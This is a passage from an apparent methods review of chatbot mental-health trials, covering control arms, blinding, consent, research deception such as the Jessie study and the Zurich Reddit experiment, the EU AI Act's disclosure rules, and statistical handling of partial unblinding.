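A closer control keeps the app and removes only the generated text. Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025) did this in *When LLMs Can't Help* with a diet coach that sent messages about users' food diaries. The basic version filled prewritten templates with figures on calories and nutrients. A second version used a language model to reword the templates. A third did the same and also offered counselling, for instance to someone who ate more under stress. Eighty-one people completed the seven-week trial, with 26 to 28 in each arm.

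Each version adds one feature to the previous one, so the design can show which feature matters. In a preliminary test, 20 other people compared templates with reworded messages side by side and preferred the reworded ones about 65% of the time. In the trial, where each person saw only one kind, the rewording made no clear difference to diet, mood or use of the app.

The counselling did little better. Li and colleagues report 33 comparisons between pairs of versions across diet, mood and use, and two were statistically significant. People with the counselling version moved closer to their carbohydrate targets than people with rewording alone, and they used the app on more days than people with the basic version. Chance alone would produce one or two such results in 33 comparisons. The difference in use also has a simple explanation, because the app offered counselling every Friday, which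 gave this arm an extra reason to open it.

However, the trial had only about 27 people per arm, too few for a simple comparison to reliably detect differences smaller than around three-quarters of a standard deviation. Most psychological treatments achieve less than that against a good control. The trial also used a small language model from 2024, partly because it could answer quickly on the available hardware.

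Participants in different arms can have different experiences of the same app. All three versions of the diet coach used the same software to interpret what people typed, and it handled spelling mistakes and unexpected phrasing poorly. About 59% of participants whose version had rewording complained of this, compared with 50% of those with counselling and 32% of those with the basic version. The numbers are small enough that chance could explain the gap, but perhaps people who receive fluent messages write more freely and so run into the software's limits more often. Some participants also found the diet coach limited compared with ChatGPT. If an app seems outdated in every arm, the comparison may be fair, but researchers may still learn little about what a better product could do.

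### The same model on a neutral topic

Both arms can also use the same language model and differ in what people discuss with it. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, ran the largest trial of this kind. They gave 2,302 UK adults a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Participants in eight of the nine arms received advice about health, work or relationships from chatbots with slightly different instructions. Those in the ninth, the control arm, talked about a hobby or interest.

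Immediately afterwards, people who had received advice scored 0.09 lower on a combined measure of well-being than those who had talked about hobbies (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower). Two to three weeks later, the gap had shrunk to 0.02 (0.07 lower to 0.04 higher). Some of the advice chatbots had access to personal details, such as the participant's answers to earlier questionnaires. At follow-up, their users were doing slightly better than users of advice chatbots without such details, but no better than the hobby group.

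Everyone in this trial spent 20 minutes with a fluent, friendly chatbot and answered the same well-being questions, which rules out many explanations that a waiting list would have left open. With this kind of control, a participant discussing gardening need not know that others are discussing their marriages, but in this trial she might have suspected it. Before random assignment, every participant chose health, work or relationships and answered 16 questions about it, so someone could describe trouble with her manager and then be assigned to talk about gardening.

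Participants assigned to talk about hobbies might have been disappointed or relieved, but the results show no sign of disappointment on average, since the hobby group felt better straight after the conversation. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that talking about hobbies briefly lifted people's mood. Thinking about a problem for 20 minutes may also have kept the other participants' mood low. Because every arm included a conversation, the trial cannot fully separate these explanations, or show how well-being would have changed if people had only answered the questionnaires again.

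### The same model with another voice or task

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI in which all participants used ChatGPT, so the controls were also versions of the product. The researchers asked 981 people to use it for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and separately to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They treated text and open-ended conversation as the controls.

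Open-ended conversation is a poor placebo for personal conversation because people in the open-ended arm could talk about anything, including the gratitude, regrets and relationships that the personal arm had instructions to discuss. Each person who did so made the two arms more alike, which would make any effect of personal conversation harder to detect. The non-personal arm would have been a better reference group, because its daily prompts covered topics such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

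The conclusions depend on the reference group. People in the personal arm ended the month lonelier and less dependent on the chatbot than people in the open-ended arm, but both differences were tiny. Because the open-ended arm was a mixture of unknown content, this comparison doesn't show that intimate conversations with a chatbot increase loneliness.

Non-personal conversation may not be neutral either. People who spent more time on it each day tended to be more dependent on the chatbot, and this link was stronger than in the open-ended arm. Nobody randomised how long people talked, so those inclined to depend on a chatbot may have used it more.

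The text arm used ordinary ChatGPT, but both voice arms had special instructions that changed what ChatGPT said as well as how it sounded. A difference between voice and text could therefore come from the wording. It could also come from the novelty of voice mode, which may have raised participants' hopes. About 70% of them had never used it, whereas nearly half used the text version at least a few times a week.

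People also talked for longer to the engaging voice (6.2 minutes a day) than to the neutral voice (5.6) or the text version (4.4). Fang and colleagues adjusted their main results for daily use, but the assigned version had influenced how long people talked. If a pleasant voice affects loneliness partly by keeping people in conversation, this adjustment removes some of the effect that the trial was meant to measure. It can also introduce bias, for the same reason that adjusting for participants' guesses about their arm can.

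Average loneliness fell slightly during the month, and people also socialised less. Because every arm used a chatbot, Fang and colleagues caution that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Close controls can help show whether one version is better than another, but they often can't show whether either is better than no chatbot.

### Can a chatbot be inert?

Unlike a sugar pill, an ordinary conversation with a chatbot may contain some of the treatment under test. The hobby chatbot in the UK trial had no instruction to give advice, yet it offered about 0.4 pieces of advice per exchange. At follow-up, 59.5% of the hobby group said they had followed its advice, compared with 75.6% of the people who had discussed personal matters.

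This could hide a real benefit. Suppose that following a chatbot's advice raises well-being by an amount *g*, whatever the advice is about, and that the arms differ in no other way. The expected difference between the arms is then:

(0.756 − 0.595) × *g* = 0.161 × *g*

At follow-up, the interval for the difference included an advantage of up to 0.04 for personal advice. The results are therefore compatible with a gain, *g*, of up to about 0.25 (0.04/0.161) for each person who followed advice. If the hobby chatbot had given no advice, the expected difference would have been 0.756 × *g*, nearly five times as large, and the trial would have been far more likely to detect it.

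However, this calculation rests on an assumption that favours the advice-giving chatbots. The software that counted pieces of advice had instructions to include suggestions of games the user might enjoy. A new board game probably helps most people less than a sensible plan for dealing with a manager. If hobby advice does little good, the two arms differed in how much useful advice they gave, and the trial is fairly strong evidence that a single advice conversation has no lasting benefit for the general public. In both arms, people who followed advice improved more than those who did not. But participants chose whether to follow it, and people who are ready to make changes may improve anyway.

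Researchers could try to make the control chatbot inert by forbidding it to advise or sympathise, but this could make the chatbot under test look better than it is. If a user mentioned a sleepless night, for example, the control might reply with a question about an unrelated hobby. Users would soon decide that they had the inferior version, which could lower their mood or their ratings.

There is little direct evidence on how much a dull chatbot disappoints people. Users of Woebot's rules-based version were as satisfied as users of the generative version, but people who now use a capable model every day may be less forgiving of a dull one.

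A completely inert chatbot probably can't exist, because even a bland one takes up users' time, gives them a kind of attention and gets them to put things into words. But, as in trials of talking therapies, a control only needs to leave out the component being tested. To test advice, researchers could use a chatbot that responds sympathetically but never makes suggestions.

Researchers can also compare several doses of one ingredient instead of using an inert control, as Kirk and colleagues did with five settings of warmth. If well-being rises steadily with the dose, the ingredient probably affects it. A lack of change across doses is harder to interpret, because the lowest dose may already be enough to have the full effect.

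Researchers can also add a third arm with no chatbot, like the untreated arm in a three-arm drug trial. If people given the control chatbot improve no more than people given no chatbot, the control chatbot is probably close to inert.

### What reviews of chatbot trials have found

In a review published in November 2026, chatbots did not appear most effective when compared with waiting lists, as they should if weak controls exaggerate benefits. The review, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026), pooled ten trials and found that chatbots reduced depressive symptoms by an average of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.62). The table divides the trials by type of control.

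| Control | Trials | Participants | Reduction in depression, in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book or e-book | 5 | 312 | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.76) |
| Waiting list | 3 | 814 | 0.19 (0.05 to 0.33) |
| Conventional care | 2 | 175 | 0.09 (−0.21 to 0.39) |

The difference between the three groups was statistically significant (p = 0.024). Taken at face value, the figures suggest that people do worse with a self-help book than on a waiting list. Disappointment at getting a book instead of a chatbot could explain this, but the trials differed in too many other ways to support that explanation.

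Age is one of those differences. In four of the five book trials, the average age was under 27, and Yuan and colleagues found larger effects in younger people. The book trials were also much smaller, with about 60 participants each, compared with about 270 in the waiting-list trials. Small trials tend to report larger effects, partly because those with disappointing results are less likely to be published, and the review found some statistical signs of this pattern. Results also varied widely among the waiting-list trials. The largest, with 487 people in Malawi, found a reduction of only 0.07, and the interval in the table looks too narrow to reflect that variation.

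Yuan and colleagues rated several of the trials as having a high or unclear risk of bias from lack of blinding. Participants will almost certainly notice that they are talking to a chatbot, and most of the outcomes were self-reported. The reviewers rated the overall evidence as low certainty and said they could not tell how much, or in which direction, the lack of blinding had distorted it.

One of their results suggests that the bias has limits. Eight of the ten trials also measured anxiety, and the chatbots had practically no effect on it (0.03 standard deviations, 95% interval from 0.15 better to 0.09 worse). If people who knew they had the chatbot had given more favourable answers to everything, their anxiety scores should have improved as well. This is not conclusive, because people may have expected the chatbot to help with low mood in particular.

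The true effect may also vary widely between settings. The reviewers estimate that a future trial of the same kind could find anything from a large benefit of 1.09 standard deviations to a harm of 0.30. Only two of the ten trials tested chatbots that generated their own replies, so the review provides little evidence about current products.

An earlier and larger meta-analysis found smaller effects on depression. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a 2026 review of reviews, reports that its 18 trials, with 3,477 participants, showed an average reduction of 0.26 standard deviations in depression and 0.19 in anxiety. Five of the trials used waiting lists and two gave the control arm no treatment. The others used a range of controls, including books, usual treatment, virtual reality therapy and a daily rating of one's emotions. Because the controls varied so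 much, these averages do not measure the effect of chatbots against any single alternative. According to Tong and colleagues, the benefits had disappeared three months later.

In a protocol published in March 2026, Druart and colleagues plan to examine the controls in studies since January 2023 in which patients read text generated by a language model. Two reviewers will independently record what the control arm received, whether the researchers justified that choice, and who was blinded. They will then judge whether the control suits the study's aim, and whether it deals adequately with placebo responses and, separately, with placebo effects. Studies without a control will count as inadequately controlled if their aim required one. The team had not begun full screening when it submitted the protocol in December 2025.

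The team also intends to compare how often studies with different kinds of control report positive results. This comparison will have the same problem as the one by Yuan and colleagues, because researchers who choose waiting lists may also study different patients, run smaller trials or test weaker chatbots. A trial could avoid this problem by randomising people to one chatbot or to one of several controls, such as a waiting list, a book and a second chatbot. It would then compare every control with the same chatbot, in the same kind of patient, over the same number of weeks.

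## What participants may be told and what may be concealed

Researchers must decide how much to tell participants about the control arm. A vague consent form makes it harder for participants to work out which arm they are in, but it also means they join without knowing what the trial compares.

### Consent to not knowing

Before people join a blinded drug trial, researchers tell them the risks and explain that they will be randomly assigned either the drug or a placebo. Participants agree not to find out which one they are taking until later. This isn't deception, because everything the researchers told them is true and they know which fact is missing.

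Chatbot researchers often go further and withhold the difference between the arms. *Can a Funny Chatbot Make a Difference?* (Sun, Teljeur and colleagues, 2024) randomised 66 people to a humorous chatbot, a plain one or no chatbot for ten days, to see which would get them to walk more. The researchers told the chatbot groups that the study was about the effects of talking to a chatbot, but not that there were two styles. The group with the humorous chatbot still rated theirs as funnier, so concealing the difference did not stop people from noticing the humour.

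The concealment may have prevented disappointment, however. The humorous group averaged 8,349 steps a day, the plain group 6,210 and the group without a chatbot 6,466. People with the plain chatbot had no reason to think they were missing out on jokes, so they probably didn't walk less out of disappointment. Chance could account for some of the gap, since each group had only about 22 people and step counts varied widely.

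Researchers can also withhold their hypothesis. For example, they can explain that one chatbot has memory and the other doesn't, without saying that they expect memory to reduce loneliness. Participants lose little by this, because they can weigh up what will happen to them without knowing the hypothesis.

Giving participants false information is a bigger step than openly withholding facts. Participants who know that a fact is missing can ask about it or decide that they don't mind, but those who believe something false don't know that there is anything to ask. In the psilocybin study described earlier, the researchers told participants that they might receive any of five drugs, but used only one.

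Withholding information can mislead participants as effectively as telling them something false. In the acupuncture trials that Hróbjartsson and colleagues reviewed, nobody told the patients that some of the acupuncture was fake, and most will have assumed theirs was real.

### How the wording sets expectations

Suppose a trial compares a chatbot that generates its own replies with one that picks from prewritten replies. The table shows five ways to describe the trial to participants and what each would probably lead them to expect.

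| Wording | What participants learn | Likely expectations |
|---|---|---|
| "You will use a wellbeing chatbot." | Nothing about a comparison | Similar in both arms, and based on chatbots they already know |
| "You will use one of two versions of a wellbeing chatbot." | That there is a difference, but not what it is | Similar at first, though some people will look for signs that theirs is the better one |
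| "One version writes its own replies and the other uses replies written by people. We don't know which helps more." | The difference, without a ranking | Mixed, because some people will prefer replies written by people |
| "You will use an advanced AI or a basic script." | The difference and a ranking | High hopes in anyone who thinks she has the AI, and disappointment in anyone who suspects the script |
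| "You will use an advanced AI." (told to everyone) | Something false in one arm | High in both arms until the script gives itself away |

Researchers could test these predictions in a pilot study by randomising the wording and asking people how much they expect the chatbot to help, once after they read the description and again after the first conversation.

The third wording comes closest to consent in a drug trial. It makes it easier for participants to identify their arm than "one of two versions" does, but those who identify it have less reason to feel cheated than participants who were hoping for "an advanced AI". The CoPPS guideline suggests describing the control as the same treatment with one component left out. This is also honest, but it can lead people to think of the control as the lesser version.

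The vaguer second wording is easier to defend when the arms differ only in style than when they differ in risk. Participants need to know, for instance, if a chatbot will store what they say about their health. Researchers can often disclose this risk without revealing the arms by telling everyone that the chatbot may keep and use earlier conversations.

### Presenting a chatbot as a person

Some researchers hide that a participant's conversation partner is an AI, to separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of believing that a person is listening. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example with a language model, an experiment from April 2023. Participants chatted for 15 minutes with an AI, a chatbot posing as a human or a real person, or they watched YouTube or did nothing.

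The chatbot, called Jessie, ran on a version of GPT-3. To make it seem human, the researchers showed participants a waiting screen, as if they were looking for a partner, and made longer replies take longer to arrive. They expected many people to realise that Jessie was a chatbot, so they planned for 200 participants in this group and about 100 in each of the others. Only 37% believed they had talked to a human. Jessie's instructions may have made the deception less convincing, since they described a companion who "always responds with lengthy messages" and could talk for hours.

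The researchers excluded the other 63%, which left 32 believers. Loneliness fell by 9.9 points among these believers and by 6.8 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI. The two groups are no longer comparable, because the researchers randomised who was told that Jessie was human and then kept only those who believed it. The difference therefore doesn't establish that believing in a human partner helps.

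An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose that 40% of people are trusting, and that any friendly chat lowers their loneliness by 12 points. The other 60% are wary, and a chat lowers theirs by 5 points. Believing that the partner is human has no effect on anyone. The group that knows it is talking to an AI contains both types, so its average improvement is:

0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.8 points

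Only the trusting people in the deceived group believe the story. Once the researchers exclude the rest, the average improvement is 12 points, so belief seems to add 4.2 points even though it actually has no effect. The conversation itself can create a similar bias, because someone who enjoyed it may be more likely to conclude that they were talking to a person.

The real groups already differed before the chat, with an average loneliness score of 42.7 among the believers and 33.5 among people who knew they had an AI. Chance can produce such a gap in small groups, but the gap matters whatever its cause, because people who start with high scores tend to improve more through regression to the mean.

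The study had two further problems. If people assigned to a human partner found no match within a minute, the software moved them to Jessie, so their group depended partly on who else was online. The researchers also removed doubters from Jessie's group but kept those who doubted a real human partner. Ballot and colleagues' debates about conspiracy theories had a similar imbalance.

The main finding of De Freitas and colleagues doesn't depend on the participants who believed that Jessie was human, since loneliness fell about as much with an openly artificial partner (6.8 points) as with a real person (7.1). Keeping the doubters would have preserved the randomisation, but the comparison would then have shown the effect of being told that Jessie was human, which most people didn't believe.

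### Undercover AI in 2025 and 2026

Newer models are harder to spot in text. In *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2025) placed GPT-5 in three-person groups that had to rank items for surviving a plane crash in winter. They told participants they would work with two other "students". They instructed the model never to mention being an AI, and its messages included occasional typos.

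Much of the same team then reported a larger set of experiments in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), in which 786 people judged their teammates after working with them in a group chat. This table is based on the paper's counts. Bang's index here describes judgements about teammates instead of guesses about trial arms.

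| Teammate | Judged AI | Judged human | Not sure | Bang index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 217 (32%) | 358 (52%) | 110 (16%) | −0.21 |
| Human | 245 (28%) | 495 (56%) | 147 (17%) | 0.28 |

The two values add up to 0.07, so participants' judgements hardly depended on what the teammate really was. A computer could classify the teammates very accurately, so the conversations did contain usable clues. But participants relied on impressions such as speed, fluency and a scripted manner, which were only weakly related to the teammate's true identity.

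*The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) reports a detection rate of 30.8%, and *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) reports 25.5% for a supportive AI and 31.6% for a contrarian one. The two papers' data probably overlap, so their figures should not count as independent confirmation.

For *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) recorded 200 video calls between people and AI characters with synthetic faces and voices, without telling the people beforehand that they would meet an AI. Afterwards, 80.5% said they had realised within ten seconds, and only 1% said they never had. These figures may overstate how readily people noticed, because participants were asked how long it had taken them to realise that they were talking to an AI. Anyone who hadn't noticed learned this from the question and may have been embarrassed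 to admit it.

A researcher could therefore probably pass off a current model as a person in a short group chat, but not yet in a video call. Neither result shows what would happen over a month of private conversations, when a participant could ask her partner to phone or meet. Some participants who were truthfully told that their partner was human would also doubt it, since participants mistook 28% of their human teammates for AI.

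### The case for and against concealment

Researchers who hide an AI usually argue that they couldn't answer their research question otherwise. De Freitas and colleagues needed to vary what people believed while keeping the quality of the conversation the same. In the survival task, the researchers wanted to see how people reason together when they have no expectations about AI. In these experiments and the video calls, adults agreed to take part in a study and an ethics board approved the procedure. The conversations were short and the tasks mostly harmless.

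The main objection to deception is that it takes a decision away from the person it concerns. Someone might refuse to discuss her loneliness with a machine, and researchers have no right to assume she wouldn't mind. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst describes taking part in research as a service and argues that people must therefore know about the risks, even low ones.

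Researchers can partly address this objection by debriefing participants, which means explaining the deception afterwards. Debriefing corrects the false belief and can give people a chance to withdraw their data. But participants can't take back what they have already confided, and learning the truth may itself harm them. Someone who talked to Jessie for 15 minutes will probably be only mildly surprised, but a lonely person who learns after a month that her new friend never existed could end up worse off than before the trial. She may also disbelieve the next researcher who truthfully tells her that her conversation partner is human.

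### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich did not ask participants for consent at all. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used language models to argue with users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The bots posted more than a thousand comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Some posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

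Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports the researchers' defence that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, and that they had checked every comment for harm. The forum's moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't agreed. That is a fair point, although old posts can't show whether their writers would have changed their minds.

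The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. The researchers later decided not to publish. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had recommended changes beforehand, but its advice wasn't binding. According to Swissinfo, the committee planned stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before experiments.

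The researchers wrote in their draft, quoted by iAfrica, that users never raised concerns that an AI might have written the comments. This is weak evidence that nobody suspected an AI, because the researchers never asked. The models' instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

Researchers cannot treat the Jessie and Reddit cases alike just because both hid an AI. Jessie's partners had agreed to be in a study and could leave it. The Reddit users had no chance to agree or to leave, and many were discussing views that mattered to them in what they thought was a community of people.

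### Agreeing in advance to be misled

A commenter on Retraction Watch's report, citing the ethicist Sissela Bok, suggested asking people to consent to a type of secret without revealing its content. In a chatbot trial, researchers could tell everyone before they join that some of the information they receive will be incomplete or false, and that they will learn the truth at the end. Anyone who objects can decline. The warning may make participants suspicious, but it should do so equally in every arm.

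Researchers can often avoid lying by saying, "Your partner may be a person or an AI, and we will tell you which at the end." This is true for every participant and resembles what people are told in a drug trial. The results from Yan and colleagues suggest that such blinding could work in short text chats, but their participants had no such warning, and people who are warned may look harder for clues. This wording can't make participants certain that they are talking to a human, so it would not suit a study of that belief.

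### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to design their systems so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. A separate duty to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way took effect the same day, but systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

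This disclosure duty concerns whether the partner is an AI, not which model, instructions or memory it has. Researchers can therefore run a blinded comparison of two chatbots, as long as participants know that both are chatbots.

In some studies, researchers may even conceal that participants are talking to an AI. The Act does not cover systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of a study of whether people can tell a speaking AI from a human, which needs no disclosure. If the same system has other uses, the duty to disclose applies to those. A purpose-built chatbot like Jessie would probably qualify for the exclusion, but a commercial companion app posing as a person probably would not. The Act also exempts testing before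 a product's launch, but not in real-world conditions, so a company can't rely on that exemption to try out a new chatbot on people at home.

Article 50 also requires organisations that use AI to recognise emotions from biometric data to inform the people exposed to it. Researchers running a trial like the one by Wei and colleagues, in which a headset secretly passed on heart rate and pupil size, would have to inform participants unless the trial fell under the research exclusion.

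The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The European Commission approved the text on 20 July 2026, but its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) says the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages. The web page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers the translations.

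Ethical standards and data protection law still apply under the research exclusion. A team that repeated the Reddit experiment in the EU today with bots built only for research might not breach Article 50, but it would still have to justify the lack of participants' consent to an ethics committee.

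## Designing and analysing a trial when blinding is partial

In a trial that compares a warm chatbot with a neutral one, many participants will probably notice the style of the one they use. The research team can still limit how much participants' beliefs about their chatbot distort the result, and estimate how large the remaining distortion might be. The methods for doing this depend on which effect the team wants to measure.

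### Choosing the effect to estimate

Suppose that after a month the people with the warm chatbot are less lonely than the people with the neutral one. The difference between the arms is the total effect of assigning people to warmth, including any benefit that came from raised hopes. The team might instead want to know what difference would remain if everyone had the same hopes. *Causal Inference in Studies with Functional Unmasking* calls this the controlled direct effect:

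Controlled direct effect = average of [Y(warm, e) − Y(neutral, e)]

Here Y(warm, e) is a person's outcome with the warm chatbot and an expectancy of e, and Y(neutral, e) is the same person's outcome with the neutral chatbot and the same expectancy. Nobody can observe both, so a trial can only estimate the average difference.

The argument for holding users' beliefs equal is that only the effect measured this way is due to the chatbot's configuration. A company could raise users' hopes by advertising any chatbot as friendly, without changing its instructions. Hopes also shift with the news, so a benefit that depends on them may not last, as critics feared with MDMA.

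However, beliefs are not held equal when people use chatbots at home. People who choose a chatbot with memory will know that it remembers them. If that knowledge makes them hopeful and less lonely, a health service deciding whether to offer the chatbot should count the benefit. *Causal Inference in Studies with Functional Unmasking* accepts that expectancy can be part of how a treatment works, but suggests that people who hold this view should show that its benefits last.

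In an ordinary unblinded trial, participants given the neutral chatbot may be disappointed because they know that others got a warm one. Everyday users have no such comparison, so the trial does not measure the effect in everyday use. A trial meant to guide deployment should therefore give participants roughly the information that future users will have, and report the total effect as its main result. A trial meant to test whether warmth itself helps should prioritise the effect with beliefs held equal.

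Measuring participants' hopes before the trial is not enough. Randomisation balances those hopes at the start, but they can diverge once some participants talk to a chatbot that seems to care and others talk to one that sounds impersonal.

### How much unequal beliefs add

A simple model shows how beliefs enter the result. Score each participant's belief as 1 if she thinks she has the more promising version, 0 if she thinks she has the other one, and 0.5 if she can't tell. Then suppose that:

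Outcome = personal starting level + true effect (warm arm only) + (effect of belief) × belief

Averaging this within each arm and subtracting one arm from the other removes the starting levels, which randomisation makes equal on average. What remains is:

Observed difference = true effect + (effect of belief) × (difference in mean belief between arms)

The "true effect" in the table is the controlled direct effect, assumed to be 0.10 standard deviations. The assumed effect of belief is 0.40, which is between the 0.2 to 0.3 typical of the chatbot experiments described earlier and the 0.56 that Hróbjartsson and colleagues found, mostly in acupuncture trials.

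| | Mean belief, warm arm | Mean belief, neutral arm | Added by belief | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal beliefs | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Equal beliefs | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.40 × 0 = 0 | 0.10 |

When beliefs differ between the arms, the warm chatbot looks more than three times as effective as it is. Equal beliefs raise the average in both arms by 0.30, so they don't change the difference between the arms, even though most people in the neutral arm are wrong about which chatbot they have.

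Simulations in *Random guess and wishful thinking are the best blinding scenarios* (Bang, 2016) fit this formula. In one set, the treatment had no effect, but people who thought they had it reported outcomes 0.2 standard deviations too high on average, and people who thought they had the control reported them 0.2 too low. When 60% of each arm guessed "treatment", 20% "control" and 20% neither, the bias was zero. When 60% of each arm guessed correctly and 20% wrongly, it was 0.16. The formula also gives 0.16 for the second case, because the effect of belief is 0.4, the mean beliefs in the two arms are 0.7 and 0.3, and 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.16.

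Readers can often calculate the belief gap from published figures, because it is half the sum of the two arms' Bang indices when "don't know" answers count in the denominator. In the MDMA trial, the indices sum to 1.47, so the gap is about 0.74.

The formula assumes that belief adds the same amount in both arms. Suppose instead that it adds 0.60 with the warm chatbot and 0.40 with the neutral one, perhaps because hopeful people confide more and the warm chatbot responds better when they do. If three-quarters of the people in each arm are hopeful, belief adds an average of 0.45 with the warm chatbot and 0.30 with the neutral one, so the observed difference is 0.25. There is no single true effect to recover, because warmth helps doubtful people by 0.10 and hopeful people by 0.30, and 0.25 is the average across the group.

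The formula also assumes that a half-held belief has half the effect, and that the belief influenced the outcome rather than the reverse. And it requires researchers to measure the right belief. As *Causal Inference in Studies with Functional Unmasking* points out, people comparing two brands of vitamin E may know which one they are taking and expect the same benefit from both. Researchers should therefore calculate the gap in expected benefit as well as the gap in guesses about treatment.

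### Why adjusting for guesses can mislead

At the FDA's advisory meeting on MDMA, a statistical consultant to Lykos showed the drug's effect separately for patients who believed they had taken it and those who did not. In simulations, *Causal Inference in Studies with Functional Unmasking* shows that this kind of analysis can make a beneficial treatment appear harmful, even though it seems to hold belief constant.

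In an invented trial, each arm has 100 people, half of them sociable and half reserved. With the neutral chatbot, sociable people end with a well-being score of 60 and reserved people with 50. The warm chatbot adds two points for everyone. People's beliefs about which chatbot they have don't affect their well-being, but sociable people are more likely to find any chatbot friendly. In the warm arm, all 50 sociable people and 30 of the reserved people guess that they have the warm chatbot. In the neutral arm, 30 sociable people and no reserved people guess this.

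| Guess | Average, warm arm | Average, neutral arm | Apparent effect of warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Warm" | 58.25 (80 people) | 60.00 (30 people) | −1.75 |
| "Neutral" | 52.00 (20 people) | 52.86 (70 people) | −0.86 |
| Everyone | 57.00 (100 people) | 55.00 (100 people) | +2.00 |

Warmth helps everyone, but it seems to do harm when researchers compare participants who made the same guess, whichever guess that was. Participants who guess "warm" in the neutral arm are all sociable, while those who guess "warm" in the warm arm are a mix of sociable and less sociable people, so the two groups are not comparable. This is collider bias, which arises because both the assigned chatbot and the participant's personality influence the guess. Adding the guess to a regression causes the same problem.

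Researchers disagree about how far to pursue such corrections. Flameling and colleagues list the correct guess rate curve, a method that adjusts a trial's result for unblinding, among the improvements that are easy to adopt. Bang would accept analysing participants separately by their guess as exploratory work but is wary of statistical corrections. *Causal Inference in Studies with Functional Unmasking* argues that a method which resamples participants until expectancy is balanced can even get the direction of the effect wrong. The invented trial supports the more cautious view, since a reader could not tell from its published guesses that personality had influenced them.

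### Early ratings, randomised messages and sensitivity analysis

Expectancy ratings, like guesses about allocation, are most useful when collected before the treatment has had time to work. When the treatment is a warm conversational style, that time is short, because a kind reply may lift someone's mood within minutes. A person who already feels better may then expect more improvement, and that expectation may lift their mood further. The team should therefore measure mood and expectancy together, straight after the first conversation.

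These ratings show directly whether participants' expectations differ between the arms. It is harder to use them to estimate what the treatment effect would be if expectations were equal. Researchers must have measured everything that influences both expectations and the outcome, such as earlier expectations, first impressions and early mood, and they need a large sample and methods designed for the purpose. Even then, the estimate holds only early expectations constant.

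Randomising what people hear avoids some of these assumptions. For a psychedelic trial, *Causal Inference in Studies with Functional Unmasking* suggests adding a fish oil capsule, with a message that it may strengthen or weaken the drug's antidepressant effect. A chatbot trial could use a message alone, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did when they randomised what people learned about a persuasive chatbot. Half of each arm might read that some researchers expect a friendly chatbot to help more than a plain one, and the other half that some expect the plain one to help more, provided both statements are true.

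If the two messages were equally convincing, they would shift beliefs equally far in opposite directions. With a true effect of 0.10, a belief effect of 0.40 and belief gaps of 0.6 and −0.6, the warm chatbot's measured advantage would be 0.34 after one message and −0.14 after the other. Their average, 0.10, is the true effect. Dividing the difference between them, 0.48, by the difference between the belief gaps, 1.2, gives the belief effect of 0.40.

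Real messages are unlikely to be so well matched, and these tell everyone how the versions differ. The comparison between the messages is also imprecise, because with a given number of participants, the standard error of the difference between the two results is twice that of the overall effect of warmth.

A sensitivity analysis needs no extra participants. The team calculates how strong the effect of belief would have to be to explain all of the observed difference. With an observed difference of 0.34 and a belief gap of 0.6, the effect would have to be 0.34/0.6, or 0.57, which is about as strong as the bias in the acupuncture trials. If the effect were only 0.20, the warm chatbot would keep an advantage of 0.22.

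The gap in this calculation should come from early answers, because late beliefs may result from the improvement. Subtracting their effect would then remove part of a real benefit.

### Keeping the trial's staff unaware

Allocation concealment takes more care when participants can recognise their arm. Suppose software assigns people in blocks of four, two to each arm. A recruiter who hears that the first three got the warm, neutral and warm versions knows the next person will get the neutral one. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a study of 179 unblinded trials in which small blocks were associated with tampering. To make assignments harder to predict, a server can draw each one independently or vary the block size at random.

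Outcome assessors can often be blinded even when participants can't, according to *20b. How blinding was achieved*, the EQUATOR Network's guidance page on one item of the CONSORT checklist. In a chatbot trial, an interviewer who has had no earlier contact with participants can ask them not to describe the chatbot, and can record each time someone does. People who rate the distress in a conversation can read the participant's messages with the chatbot's replies removed.

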